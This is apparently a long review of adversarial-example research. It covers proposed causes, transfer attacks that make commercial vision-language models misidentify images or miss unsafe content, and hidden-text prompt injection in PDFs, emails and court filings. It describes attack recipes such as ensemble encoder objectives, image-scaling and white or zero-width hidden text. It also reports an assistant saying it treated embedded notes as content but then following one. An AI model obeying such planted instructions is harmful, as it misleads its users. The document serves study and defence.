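Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples exist because networks are too linear. Designers build networks from parts that behave almost linearly because this makes them easier to train, so thousands of tiny changes can add up as they do in the linear score example. Szegedy and colleagues had earlier pictured adversarial examples as rare pockets that random sampling would hardly ever hit, and others had blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks.

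Several of their experiments supported this. As they scaled up a perturbation, the network's scores changed along nearly straight lines, and the wrong answers persisted over a wide range, which would not happen if they occurred only in small pockets. A purely linear classifier that told 3s from 7s with 1.6% error was wrong 99% of the time after the attack. Averaging twelve networks hardly helped, since a perturbation designed for the whole group still produced 91.1% error.

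Goodfellow and colleagues also tried a radial basis function network, a very nonlinear model that responds strongly only to inputs close to a stored pattern. It misclassified 55.4% of the altered digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on ordinary digits. The low confidence in effect marked the misclassified digits as unfamiliar. Such networks do not generalise well, however, and when the researchers tried deeper versions, those that resisted attack could not learn even their training examples properly.

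Near-linearity cannot be the whole explanation. If the loss rose in a straight line, one large step would work as well as many small ones, but Salvatore and colleagues note that many small steps work better. Mądry and colleagues also found successful perturbations that pointed partly against the gradient at the original image. Nor does near-linearity explain why training produces weights that respond to patterns people cannot see.

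### Patterns that predict the label but mean nothing to people

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that those patterns are useful. They define a feature as any number that can be computed from an image, such as a measure of how furry it looks. If the label y is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, a feature f is useful when y × f(x) is positive on average. It is robust if the average stays positive even after an attacker applies the worst allowed perturbation to each picture. Some features are useful but not robust. They predict the label in ordinary photographs, but a small perturbation can reverse them. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not favour furriness over a faint texture that predicts cats equally well.

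In their main experiment, they took a photograph of, say, a dog, perturbed it slightly until a standard network classified it as a cat, and labelled it "cat". They did this to a whole training set, so every image still looked like its original class to a person but had a different label. Then they trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

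| Labels in training | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, wrong label picked at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, wrong label fixed by class (every dog a "cat", for example) | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 is a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, so guessing would score 10%. The bottom row is the most striking because a network that learned from what people can see in those images would label every dog a cat and score close to zero. The new network must have learned its correct answers from the perturbations, so they must have contained patterns that also occur in unaltered photographs of cats. If different networks learn the same faint patterns, that would also help explain why attacks transfer between them.

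The journal *Distill* invited other researchers to examine the result. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two of them, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, were sceptical at first but reproduced it independently. Their follow-up experiments narrowed what the result means.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that pushing a picture towards "cat" also adds a trace of a cat's ordinary, visible features. He trained a simple classifier that could use only ten robust features. With the random labels, it classified 23.5% of ordinary test photographs correctly, so part of the score in the middle row comes from such traces. With the fixed labels, it managed only 6.81%, worse than guessing, and Goh concluded that faint non-robust patterns plausibly account for most of the result in the bottom row.

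In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed adversarial examples that exploit quirks of one classifier. A new network trained on them learned nothing that helped on real data. This shows that the explanation given by Ilyas and colleagues covers only some adversarial examples, but it does not refute them, because they had allowed for other causes from the start.

Eric Wallace found in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* that a new network can also learn from another network's ordinary mistakes, or from its labels for unrelated pictures. This suggests that the new network may just be copying the old one. Ilyas and colleagues replied that their experiment works between networks of different designs, which cannot copy each other's weights, so the new network must be copying features.

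*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) later questioned how useful these patterns are, reporting that they help much less in self-supervised learning, where a network learns from images without labels. The patterns may be shortcuts that suit one way of training more than real features of cats.

### Limits from geometry and computation

Some theorists argue that no classifier can avoid adversarial examples, because of the way distances work in many dimensions. For example, suppose a classifier reports whether a list of 150,528 coin tosses has more heads or tails. The number of heads typically differs from half by about 194, and almost always by less than 600. Someone who turns over 600 coins, or 0.4% of them, can change the answer for nearly every list. No other rule that splits the possible lists into equal halves is much harder to fool.

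Mathematicians call this concentration of measure. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) recounts proofs of similar results for points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, ball or cube. If a classifier divides such a space into a few classes of reasonable size, most points lie near a point of another class. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) extended the argument to data from certain generative models.

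Photographs, however, are not spread evenly over the space of possible images, since almost every random choice of pixel values gives static. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) estimated the effect from real data and concluded that it is not the only reason existing classifiers are easy to fool. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that a robust classifier can exist only if the data are packed into a small part of the space. Photographs seem to meet this condition. People still recognise the dog in a slightly altered photograph, which suggests that such a classifier is possible.

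Salvatore and colleagues look instead at how many images a model would classify as a cat. They start with random static, follow the gradient until the network assigns at least 90% confidence to "cat", and repeat this many times. Then they estimate how many independent directions the resulting images vary in. If the images varied equally in three directions and not at all in others, the estimate would be three. Real photographs of one kind of object vary in roughly 20 directions by this measure. The images that a standard ImageNet network classifies as one kind of object vary in more than 130,000 of the 150,528 possible directions, and nearly all of these images look like static. CLIP gave similar results, even when the phrase to match was gibberish.

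A set of images that fills almost the whole space must pass close to every photograph, including photographs of dogs. The theory therefore predicts that more robust networks accept narrower sets, and this held across 18 networks. In the most robust ones, the accepted images varied in about 250 directions, compared with about 3,060 for a standard network on the same small images. For a few classes, such as horse and deer, samples from these robust networks began to look like the animal.

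The correlation is convincing, but the direction of causation is less certain. If a very small change makes a network classify static as a cat, the samples stay close to the random images where the search began, and random images vary in every direction. The network's fragility may therefore partly cause the high measured dimension that is meant to explain it.

A robust classifier might also exist but be too hard to find. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) constructs a task that can be learned with a simple linear rule. A robust classifier for this task exists, and a moderate number of examples contains enough information to identify it, but no efficient algorithm of a broad type can learn to be robust on the task, even against small perturbations. *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues,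 2018) strengthens the result using a standard assumption from cryptography. These tasks are artificial, though, and nobody has shown that recognising photographs is hard in the same way.

### Too many features in too few dimensions

Since 2025, a proposal from research on the inner workings of networks has attracted attention. Many researchers think that a network represents each feature as a direction in the space of its internal values. A space with 500 dimensions has room for only 500 directions at right angles to one another, but a network may need to represent thousands of features. It can do so by using directions that overlap slightly, which is called superposition.

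Overlapping features interfere with each other. When the network measures the strength of one feature, its reading also includes a little of every other active feature that overlaps with it. This does little harm on ordinary images, where only a few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many. Suppose 100 unrelated features each overlap with "cat" by 0.05. Raising each of them by 0.1 adds 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5 to the network's reading for "cat", without adding anything catlike to the image. This would explain why perturbations look like noise.

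In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested the idea in toy networks that had to represent 100 features with only 20 internal units. They controlled the amount of superposition by changing how often features appeared together. More superposition generally made the networks easier to attack, and training the networks to resist attacks reduced superposition. In ResNet18, a real image classifier, they could test only the second effect, and only indirectly. A tool that reconstructs a network's internal activity from a small number of features at a time worked better on robust versions of ResNet18, as it should if those versions have less superposition. Attacks also raised the average number of active features in the last group of layers from 126 to 351.

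In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) calculated the best perturbation for a small linear network directly from the overlaps between its features. Projected gradient descent, which does not use the overlaps, found almost the same perturbations (cosine similarity 0.92 to 0.97). In image classifiers, an attack that changed the label from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", much as predicted from the overlaps.

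### Telling the explanations apart

Some of the best-known evidence fits more than one explanation. Gorton and Lewis point out that superposition could also explain the experiment with wrong labels, because a new network can learn from perturbations that each activate many real features at once. Experiments that change one supposed cause and leave the others alone are more informative.

High input dimension is the easiest cause to rule out as sufficient on its own. Salvatore and colleagues compared networks on small images that all have 3,072 values, and the networks' robust accuracy still ranged from zero to over 70% at a budget of 8/255. High dimension may still make networks easier to fool. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reports experimental evidence that it does, both for attacks meant to produce any wrong answer and for those meant to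 produce a particular one.

Ilyas and colleagues replaced every training image with one that a robust network represented the same way but that otherwise came from an unrelated picture. This removed most of the faint patterns. Networks trained on the new images in the ordinary way were substantially robust. Near-linearity or geometry alone is hard to square with this result, because the image size and the training method did not change.

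However, adversarial examples do not require such patterns. According to Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues' account of the discussion, Nakkiran also produced them for data with no non-robust features. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) prove that they exist even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing from data.

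Stevinson and colleagues varied the number of internal dimensions in a small network. When it had as many dimensions as classes, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. With fewer dimensions, the network became vulnerable on the same kind of task, which an explanation based only on the data would not predict. The evidence from real image classifiers is less clear. When Stevinson and colleagues squeezed ten classes into two dimensions just before the final layer, the overlaps predicted the pattern of attacks with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions the correlation fell to 0.16, and attacks still succeeded. Superposition in earlier layers might explain those attacks, but nobody has yet found a way to vary superposition in a full-sized network and test whether its robustness changes. The researchers say that superposition is sufficient but not necessary to cause adversarial examples.

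Salvatore and colleagues say that the field has no consensus on the cause, and the experiments suggest several causes that can operate together. What a model must sacrifice to become robust depends on the cause. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, it has to give up patterns that help it with ordinary photographs. If superposition is the main cause, it has to represent fewer features or become larger, and Mądry and colleagues found that networks need much more capacity to withstand attacks than to classify ordinary images. Fixing one cause may not be enough, since an attacker will use whichever weakness requires the smallest change.

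## Fooling commercial AI systems whose internals are secret

Projected gradient descent uses a model's gradient, which an attacker needs the model's weights to compute. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models secret, but an attacker can run the search on public models and then show the resulting picture to the private one. In 2026 several research groups did this to commercial vision-language models from all the best-known developers. Their success rates ranged from almost zero to 100%, depending on the size of the change, the pictures, the model and what counted as success.

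### Why a change computed on one model works on another

The usual attack borrows several public image encoders, most of them versions of CLIP. It starts with a source picture, which people will see, and a target picture, whose content the private model should report. If f₁, f₂ and f₃ are the encoders, x the source, t the target and δ the perturbation, the attacker looks for the δ within the budget that maximises

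cos(f₁(x + δ), f₁(t)) + cos(f₂(x + δ), f₂(t)) + cos(f₃(x + δ), f₃(t)),

where cos is cosine similarity. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that every similarity starts at 0.2. A change that exploits a quirk of one encoder might raise its similarity to 0.8 and leave the others alone, for a total of 1.2. A change that raises all three to 0.6 totals 1.8, so the search prefers it. Whatever that change exploits is common to all three encoders, and a private encoder that learned from similar pictures may well share it.

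*One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much more often attacks succeed when they are built on more encoders. On six commercial models, attacks built on a single CLIP model succeeded 60.0% of the time and attacks built on three succeeded 81.4%, while adding a fourth raised the success rate by less than one percentage point.

They also looked for the shared structure directly, by running 1,000 captioned photographs through two CLIP models and two open vision-language models and comparing which photographs each layer represents as similar. The late layers of the CLIP models resembled those of the vision-language models, sometimes more closely just before the final layer than in it. Their attack therefore matches the target in several late layers, whereas earlier attacks used only the last. Outsiders cannot make the same comparison for GPT or Claude, so the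 evidence that those models share the resemblance is that the attacks work on them.

A perturbation also transfers better if it doesn't depend on exact pixel values. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), Jia, Qin and colleagues kept varying the picture's brightness and colour balance during the search. Without this step, average success on six commercial models fell from 85.5% to 67.5%.

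Zhang and colleagues started from random noise instead of a photograph, with the phrase "Elon Musk is smoking" as the target. The finished image contained a figure resembling Musk with a cigarette, along with fragments of the words. Perturbations that transfer between models seem to contain some real content of the target, which is why so many models respond to them. A person who looks closely may see some of that content too, which is a problem for the attacker.

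### Why misperception transfers better than rule-breaking

An attacker might also want a model to break its developer's rules, for instance by giving dangerous instructions. An input that causes this is called a jailbreak. Researchers can build image jailbreaks with the same kind of search, but these have been much harder to transfer. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, a large 2024 study, found hardly any that worked broadly on models other than those used to make them.

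Some image jailbreaks did partly transfer between models that had started from identical weights and then received different amounts of training. They did not transfer when the training procedure had, in effect, given the models' connectors different starting points. A connector passes the image encoder's output to the language model, and each one translates images in its own way, whereas text reaches every model in the same form. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) later showed that text jailbreaks can transfer between vision-language models of the same kind, especially those built on the same family of language model.

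A misperception attack depends much less than a jailbreak does on the connector, which passes the encoder's output to the language model. For example, the attack makes the encoder's output for a cheap watch resemble its output for a Rolex, and every developer trains the connector to convey that an image shows a Rolex when it does. A jailbreak has to produce some unusual internal state that makes the language model comply, and developers don't train connectors to preserve such states.

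An image built to force a fixed reply from a model can fail on that same model when the question changes. *Attention Hijacking* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used projected gradient descent, with full access to the open model InternVL-2.5, to make images that produce a set sentence. They worked 92.8% of the time with the question used to make them, 34.1% with similar questions and 3.5% with questions unrelated to the picture. The paper's own method, which also makes the reply depend more on the image than on the question, worked 95.7% of the time with unrelated questions, so this weakness can be overcome, at least by an attacker with full access.

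Nie and colleagues altered pictures to fool commercial models they had no access to. The altered pictures cut the average accuracy of six such models on ordinary questions about the pictures from 60.7% to 16.1%.

### Borrowing a trusted model's authority

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, by Zhang and colleagues, examines what an attacker could lead people to believe with pictures like these. The title refers to the danger that an assistant people trust may convince them of a false claim that would carry little weight coming from an anonymous account.

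The paper distinguishes two kinds of authority. A model has epistemic authority when people believe what it tells them. It has compliance authority when people or platforms treat its willingness to handle a request as a sign that the request is acceptable. A model known for lying or ignoring its rules would have neither, so these attacks become more useful as models earn trust. Training a model to be honest and to refuse harmful requests doesn't help, because it is already responding honestly and within its rules to the picture it has, in effect, received.

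As in the seller's case, an attack must both serve the attacker's goal and satisfy the observer. Usually, the observer must see an ordinary exchange about an ordinary picture. But when the goal is to get forbidden content past a filter, the attacker's audience must recognise the content that the model missed.

Zhang and colleagues imagine an attacker, called the perception oracle, who has complete control over what the model perceives. The attacker shows the observer one picture and the model a different one, and in some settings also chooses the question. The model then answers truthfully about the wrong picture. No real attack that works by misperception can do better than this, so the oracle shows the most that such attacks could achieve in principle.

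If a model has access to the news, even the perception oracle cannot make it answer "who died today?" with the name of a living person, because no picture makes that answer truthful. The oracle can get around this if it also controls the question. In the paper's example, the observer sees a headline announcing that a famous billionaire has died, while the model receives a photograph of Elon Musk and is asked who he is. Grok, the assistant built into the social network X, answers that it is Musk. Readers who see this answer under the headline will take it as confirmation that he has died, although Grok has only identified the man in the photograph.

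### What the attacks achieved

Zhang and colleagues used only basic techniques that had been public for years, to find out what an attacker with no special skill could do. They ran two tests large enough to compare models.

| Model | Called a historical photograph fake | Named the chosen false identity | Missed the true identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.5% | Declines to identify people | Declines to identify people |
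| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 47.5% | 48.9% | 87.8% |
| GPT 5.4 | 67.5% | Declines to identify people | Declines to identify people |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.5% | 35.6% | 95.6% |
| Grok 4.2 | 97.5% | 54.4% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview | 100% | Not part of this test | Not part of this test |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Not part of this test | 22.2% | 84.4% |

For the first test, the researchers took eight photographs of well-documented events, including the Apollo 11 moon landing and the attacks of September 11, and moved each one's embedding towards the phrase "fake news". They asked each model five times whether each photograph was authentic, so each percentage is based on 40 answers about only eight pictures. Seven of the eight fooled every model at least once in five attempts. A conspiracy theorist who posts such a picture can't control which answer a particular reader gets, but if many readers ask,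 some will probably get the false one.

Some of the scored successes may come from models noticing that the images were altered, rather than from the alterations steering them towards "fake news". ChatGPT said the moon landing image "appears altered / synthetic", which was true, because the researchers had altered it. In a separate test, models that saw an altered portrait beside the original could tell from the visible noise which one was manipulated. Altering the same photographs towards something unrelated would distinguish between the two explanations. Under either explanation, ChatGPT's answer is misleading for a reader who wants to know whether the moon landing happened.

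The second test used portraits of ten celebrities. The researchers altered each portrait towards each of the other nine people, which made 90 pictures, and asked the models who was shown. Hiding the true identity was much easier than imposing a chosen one, partly because any wrong answer, or no answer, counted as hiding it. Attacks between people of the same gender worked better than attacks across genders, though ten people are too few to say much about such patterns.

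Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4 were left out because they decline to identify people in pictures, but they do not refuse reliably. Zhang and colleagues altered a screenshot of a newspaper report on the death of the South Korean actor Ahn Sung-ki, moving it towards a photograph of Musk. In every attempt, both models said the article was about Musk, although its text named Ahn.

The medical cases could do the most direct harm. The researchers altered a photograph of an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects so that it resembled a pregnancy supplement to the encoders, then asked six models whether it was safe to take while pregnant. Five answered yes in all five attempts, including Claude Opus 4.6, which had resisted best on the historical photographs. Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the drug and gave a warning. The attack also worked in reverse, making Grok warn against a common painkiller that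 doctors consider safe in pregnancy. Both cases needed a budget of 32 steps out of 255, four times the researchers' usual one, so an attentive user would have been more likely to notice the changes.

Content moderation was just as vulnerable. Zhang and colleagues took ten explicit photographs that two commercial detection services had confidently flagged, and made 100 versions of them, altered towards pictures of toys. Both services classified the altered pictures as harmless. Three image generators that had refused to redraw any of the originals accepted between 70% and 100% of the altered ones, depending on the generator and the kind of toy. One of the three, Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview, also refused every request to make new pictures from photographs of real public figures, but accepted 86% after the researchers altered the photographs towards invented faces.

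Strangely, the generated pictures mostly kept the original content. The researchers suggest that the part of the system that screens requests relies on the embedding, while the part that draws the picture relies on the visible content. If so, the attack misleads only the screening.

Nie and colleagues found a similar weakness in newer models that they used as moderators. On a standard collection of unsafe images, GPT-5.5 detected 76.3% of the originals but 9.1% of the altered versions. Claude Opus 4.8's detection rate fell from 65.7% to 1.0%. An attacker therefore has little need for a jailbreak to get forbidden pictures past a moderator.

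A subtler attack hides a single object and leaves the rest of the scene alone. In *Do Not Leave a Gap*, Guesmi and Shafique (2026) found that when an attack only suppresses an object, models tend to describe something that isn't there in its place. Their attack instead makes the model's internal representation of the object resemble that of the surrounding background. The models' descriptions then kept up to 86% of the other objects and included fewer invented details, so a reader had less reason to be suspicious. However, the attack requires full access to the model.

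### Where the attacks fail

Zhang and colleagues chose their source and target pictures by hand and acknowledge that some combinations work much better than others. Nie and colleagues paired 1,000 photographs with randomly chosen targets and still averaged a 77.1% success rate on ten commercial models, but their budget of 16 steps was twice as large. Their standard for success was also fairly lenient. The commercial model described both the altered picture and the target, another language model rated the similarity of the descriptions from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.5 counted as a success.

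A simpler attack failed much more often on random pairs. Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, attacked four small open models with full access to their image encoders. With a budget of about 13 steps, they got the target description in only 2.0% of cases on Phi-3.5-Vision and 41.2% on Granite-Vision, yet they made every model give *some* wrong description at least 93% of the time. Their search ran for only 50 iterations, compared with 300 for Nie and colleagues, so the low figures may partly reflect a weak attack. But the gap is consistent with the celebrity portrait results in that it is easy to stop a model from recognising what an image shows and much harder to make it see a particular false thing instead.

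Text in the picture also makes the attack harder, because vision-language models read well. When Zhang and colleagues altered only the photograph in a news article, the attack failed on every model they tested, so they had to alter the whole screenshot, including the words. Even then, the attack failed if someone asked what the article said about the person, since this led the model to read the headline and look up the full story.

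A long answer can also reveal the attack. Grok recommended a pair of worn-out, unbranded shoes for their "Air Jordan styling", which would puzzle anyone looking at the shoes. Zhang and colleagues also concede that even at 4 or 8 steps, some features of the target can show in high-resolution pictures, and that some users would notice them. A seller may not mind if enough shoppers fail to notice.

Looking the picture up online may not protect a model, because the perturbation can mislead the search engine too. When the researchers gave Google's reverse image search a photograph of Donald Trump altered towards Musk, it returned results about Musk.

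Cleaning the picture before the model receives it helps somewhat. Jia and colleagues tried six methods, including JPEG compression and software trained to remove perturbations, and the attack's average success rate on six commercial models fell from 85.5% to 68.8%. The best method lowered it to 58.7%. An adaptive attack, designed with the cleaning in mind, might reverse some of that drop.

Zhang and colleagues expect models to remain vulnerable for the near future, and point out that even a good defence would leave the attacker free to keep trying in private. If a defence stopped 95% of attempts and each attempt were independent, 14 attempts would give an attacker a better than even chance of succeeding at least once, and 45 would give a 90% chance. Real attempts on similar pictures are not independent, so these numbers are only a guide. The remedies the researchers propose include models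 that explain what they see, so that users can spot a mismatch, and cameras that cryptographically sign their photographs. They reported their findings to xAI, Grok's developer, in February 2026 and received no response.

### Smaller changes and newer models

Transfer weakens quickly as the budget shrinks. On six commercial models, Nie and colleagues' success rate fell from 81.4% at 16 steps to 67.3% at 12 and 47.7% at 8. At 4 steps, Zhang and colleagues almost never got a model to name the chosen celebrity, but they had more success when they only had to make the better product look worse. After they used 4 steps to alter a photograph of an Apple Watch towards a toy watch made of sweets, most of the six models switched their recommendation to a cheaper Samsung.

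An attacker with full access to a model can do more with small changes. In *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026) attacked the open model Qwen3-VL by altering a source image to match a target image, region by region, in everything the image encoder passes to the language model. An attack counted as a success only if the model named the target as the main object, confirmed that it was present and denied that the original object was there.

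| Budget (steps out of 255) | Model confirmed the target was present | Complete replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 2, images | 35.0% | 8.7% |
| 4, images | 80.6% | 38.2% |
| 8, images | 98.3% | 64.4% |
| 1, videos | 70.3% | 35.9% |

Before the replacement is complete, the model often merges the two pictures into one plausible scene. In one example, a dog on sunlit stone steps became a cat lying on the same steps.

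Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar did not test whether their changes transfer or survive compression, so a seller could not rely on them working against a commercial assistant. But they show that a model that resists transferred attacks at 4 steps can still be vulnerable to other attacks at 4 steps. Small budgets appear safe partly because current transfer methods are limited, and those methods are improving.

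In August 2026, Jia and colleagues tested their attack on five recent commercial models, with a budget of 16 steps. It succeeded 55.7 to 61.4% of the time on three versions of GPT-5.6, 75.6% on Claude Opus 5 and 81.2% on Gemini 3.7 Flash. The two best earlier attacks succeeded only 25 to 32% of the time on the GPT-5.6 models, so testing with those attacks alone would have made these models seem about twice as resistant as they were.

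Some newer models seem to resist particular attacks better. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) altered pictures and their captions together, and found the small GPT-5 models harder to fool than the small GPT-4.1 models. Letting a model reason for longer is not a reliable defence. Nie and colleagues' attack on GPT-5.5 succeeded 64% of the time with no reasoning and 70% with high reasoning effort. If the encoder has already given the model the wrong scene, longer reasoning may only help the model describe that scene better.

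Attackers also gain surprisingly little from querying the private model. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) covered parts of a picture to see how a model's description changed, then concentrated the perturbation on the parts that affected the description most. When they used the private model for this, they reached success rates of up to 97% on GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. When they used an open model instead and never contacted the private one, they still reached 93%. A company that watches for suspicious test queries would have no sign of the second attack until it received the finished picture.

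The most recent tests, from November 2026, include GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Shahgir, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Random Starts*, trained a small network on about 50,000 pairs of pictures to produce perturbations directly. Starting the strongest existing attack's search from the network's output instead of random noise raised the attack's average success rate on these three models by 4.4 percentage points.

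The larger gain is the reduction in computation. Shahgir and colleagues tested the network on six open models that they treated as black boxes. Without any search, the network succeeded 54.9% of the time and outperformed one of the leading attacks with about a hundredth of the computation. They note that perturbations that take little computation can also protect people, for example by shielding faces from automated recognition or keeping photographs from being used to train AI without permission. Someone protecting a large collection of pictures, like an attacker, doesn't know which private model will process them.

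## Hidden text and ordinary-looking wording that sway AI readers

An attacker may need only a word processor to mislead an AI system that reads documents, whereas the attacks on commercial vision-language models needed a public image encoder and a good deal of computation. In 2026 people put instructions to AI into court filings, emails, websites and research papers, where human readers would not see them. Some attacks use only visible text. In a June 2026 study, rewording a research paper's abstract raised the scores that AI reviewers gave the paper.

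### How one document can hold two texts

A PDF file contains instructions for drawing a page. It usually also has a text layer, which software can extract for searching, copying or reading aloud. Howard (2026) points out in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* that nothing guarantees that the text layer matches the page people see. When someone gives a PDF to an AI assistant, software often extracts the text layer and passes it to the model. This usually removes the colour and size of the letters, so a sentence in tiny white type reaches the model in the same form as the sentences around it.

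Emails and web pages have the same gap between what software receives and what people see. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found four common hiding methods in emails. Attackers put text in code comments, which mail programs don't display, or use styling that makes it invisible. They also encode text as strings of characters that mean nothing to a person but can be decoded by software. The fourth method uses zero-width characters, which take up no space on the screen. These characters have legitimate uses, such as controlling how letters join in some scripts, but a computer stores each one as a number like any other character, so a long run of them between two ordinary words can encode a message.

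Pictures can hide text too. Many systems shrink a large picture before the model receives it, and simple resizing software uses only some of the original pixels. Suppose it reduces a picture of 4,000 by 4,000 pixels to 1,000 by 1,000 by keeping every fourth pixel in each row and column, or one pixel in 16. An attacker who knows this can alter the million pixels that will be kept so that they form a sentence, and leave the other 15 million alone. At full size, the altered pixels are isolated dots, which may pass for faint grain in a dark or busy part of the picture. After shrinking, the other 15 million pixels are gone and the sentence is easy to read.

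Researchers call this an image-scaling attack. It depends on the resizing method and not on the model's weights, unlike the perturbations that make a cheap watch resemble a Rolex to an encoder. Software that averages all 16 pixels in each block largely prevents the attack, because the small picture then looks like the large one seen from a distance.

### Why a model may follow text it was only meant to read

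A language model receives the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the document as one long sequence, and it processes every part in the same way. Its training has also taught it to act on requests that appear in that sequence. Developers add markers that show where each part begins, and they train models not to follow instructions in documents. This training makes a model less likely to obey a document but does not rule it out. A calculator, by contrast, keeps its program separate from the numbers typed into it, so no number can change what the calculator does.

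With prompt injection, unlike with an altered photograph, the model can take in the whole input correctly and still do the wrong task.

Howard tested a mild form of this with an algebra quiz. He made two versions that looked identical on the page, each with five questions and an optional challenge. The text layer of the second version also contained a sixth question, t² − 11t + 24 = 0, and some stranger additions, including a request that the solver identify its maker and version, an item involving a cryptographic signature, and one from the horror film *The Shining*. Howard gave each version to two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, and asked for a complete answer sheet.

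Neither assistant added a sixth question to the ordinary quiz. On the altered quiz, both solved the hidden equation correctly (t is 3 or 8). Neither signed anything, repeated the line from the film, or visibly answered the question about its identity. Claude noted on its answer sheet that the sixth question was in the text layer but not on the printed page. Codex wrote that it treated notes addressed to AI as content, not instructions, but then solved the question.

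Howard ran each combination only once, so his experiment cannot show how often this happens. The harm was slight, since a teacher who read either answer sheet would have learned about the hidden question. But the assistants ignored the requests that looked out of place and accepted the one that resembled the work they already had, a pattern that would be useful to an attacker.

### Hidden instructions in court

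In 2025 the Louisiana judge Scott Schlegel warned that AI tools for summarising legal briefs could pick up instructions a judge never sees. Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (2026) quotes his warning in its account of a case that soon confirmed it.

In *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group*, a plaintiff without a lawyer sued the company in the Connecticut Superior Court in October 2025 over alleged privacy violations, discrimination and other matters. He asked for a default, which is a ruling against a side that has failed to take part in the case as required, but the chief clerk refused. On 24 July 2026 he filed another motion for default. In several places it contained instructions, in white 3-point type, for any AI model reviewing the document to agree with it and work towards reversing the clerk's refusal.

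Bush and Gray (2026), in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks*, report that Judge Walter Spader Jr. discovered the hidden instructions without software when he noticed odd white space while reviewing the filings on paper. Koebler (2026), in *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, found that the court does not use AI to process documents, so the instructions could not have worked.

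When the judge ordered the plaintiff to explain why he should not face a penalty, the plaintiff hid more white text in his reply. On the morning of the hearing he filed two documents, one with a hidden greeting in which he hoped the reader could not see him, and the other with a hidden link to a comic video about the vampire Nosferatu.

At the hearing he said that he had been auditing the court's AI systems as a dutiful citizen. He later argued to Koebler that the text could not have done any harm. If the court had no AI, nobody would have found the text, and if it did, the audit would have shown that the system could read hidden instructions. But someone running an honest test would have asked for something harmless, such as an unusual word in the summary, whereas he asked for the ruling that the clerk had refused him.

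Spader objected to the secrecy, not to AI. He wrote in his decision that a filing's integrity depends on the reader seeing what the filer wrote, and that anything said to influence a ruling must be open to the other side. He compared the hidden text to sending an automated agent to communicate covertly with a juror. He also praised AI tools for helping people who cannot afford a lawyer put together a readable case.

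The penalty, which Spader imposed on 6 August, fits that reasoning. According to QLS Proctor's *Self rep sanctioned for hiding AI prompts in pleadings* (2026), the plaintiff lost access to electronic filing and must now deliver every document in person, on paper. He may continue his case, and he may still draft with AI if he checks the results. Paper has no text layer, so even if the court scans his filings for a computer to read, the software will find little except what a person can see. Bush and Gray believe this is the first American decision to penalise a prompt injection aimed at a court.

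Two lawyers filed a claim in a labour court in the Brazilian state of Pará that contained a command in white letters on a white background. The command told any AI to contest the claim only superficially and not to challenge the documents, whatever else anyone asked it to do. The court's own AI system, Galileu, flagged the command, according to Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection*. The judge treated it as an attempt to manipulate the court's system and fined the lawyers about $16,000. However, contesting a claim is normally the defendant's job, so the lawyers may have been hoping to weaken a reply that the other side drafted with AI.

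Despite Galileu's success, hidden text may sometimes work. Techdirt reports that when lawyers tested several AI models with hidden text, some pointed it out and others did not. The known cases are also only those that somebody noticed, so they give little indication of how many filings contain hidden text that nobody has found.

### Emails and websites aimed at AI assistants

Criminals have also used hidden text, sometimes in the same message as an ordinary trick on a person. A phishing email that Barracuda analysed in October 2026 looked like internal correspondence and had a password-protected attachment, with the password in the message. Opening the attachment would lead to stolen login details or malicious software. A recipient might well ignore the email. But if their AI assistant summarised the inbox, hidden text could make the assistant describe the email as genuine or urgent, which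 might persuade them to open it.

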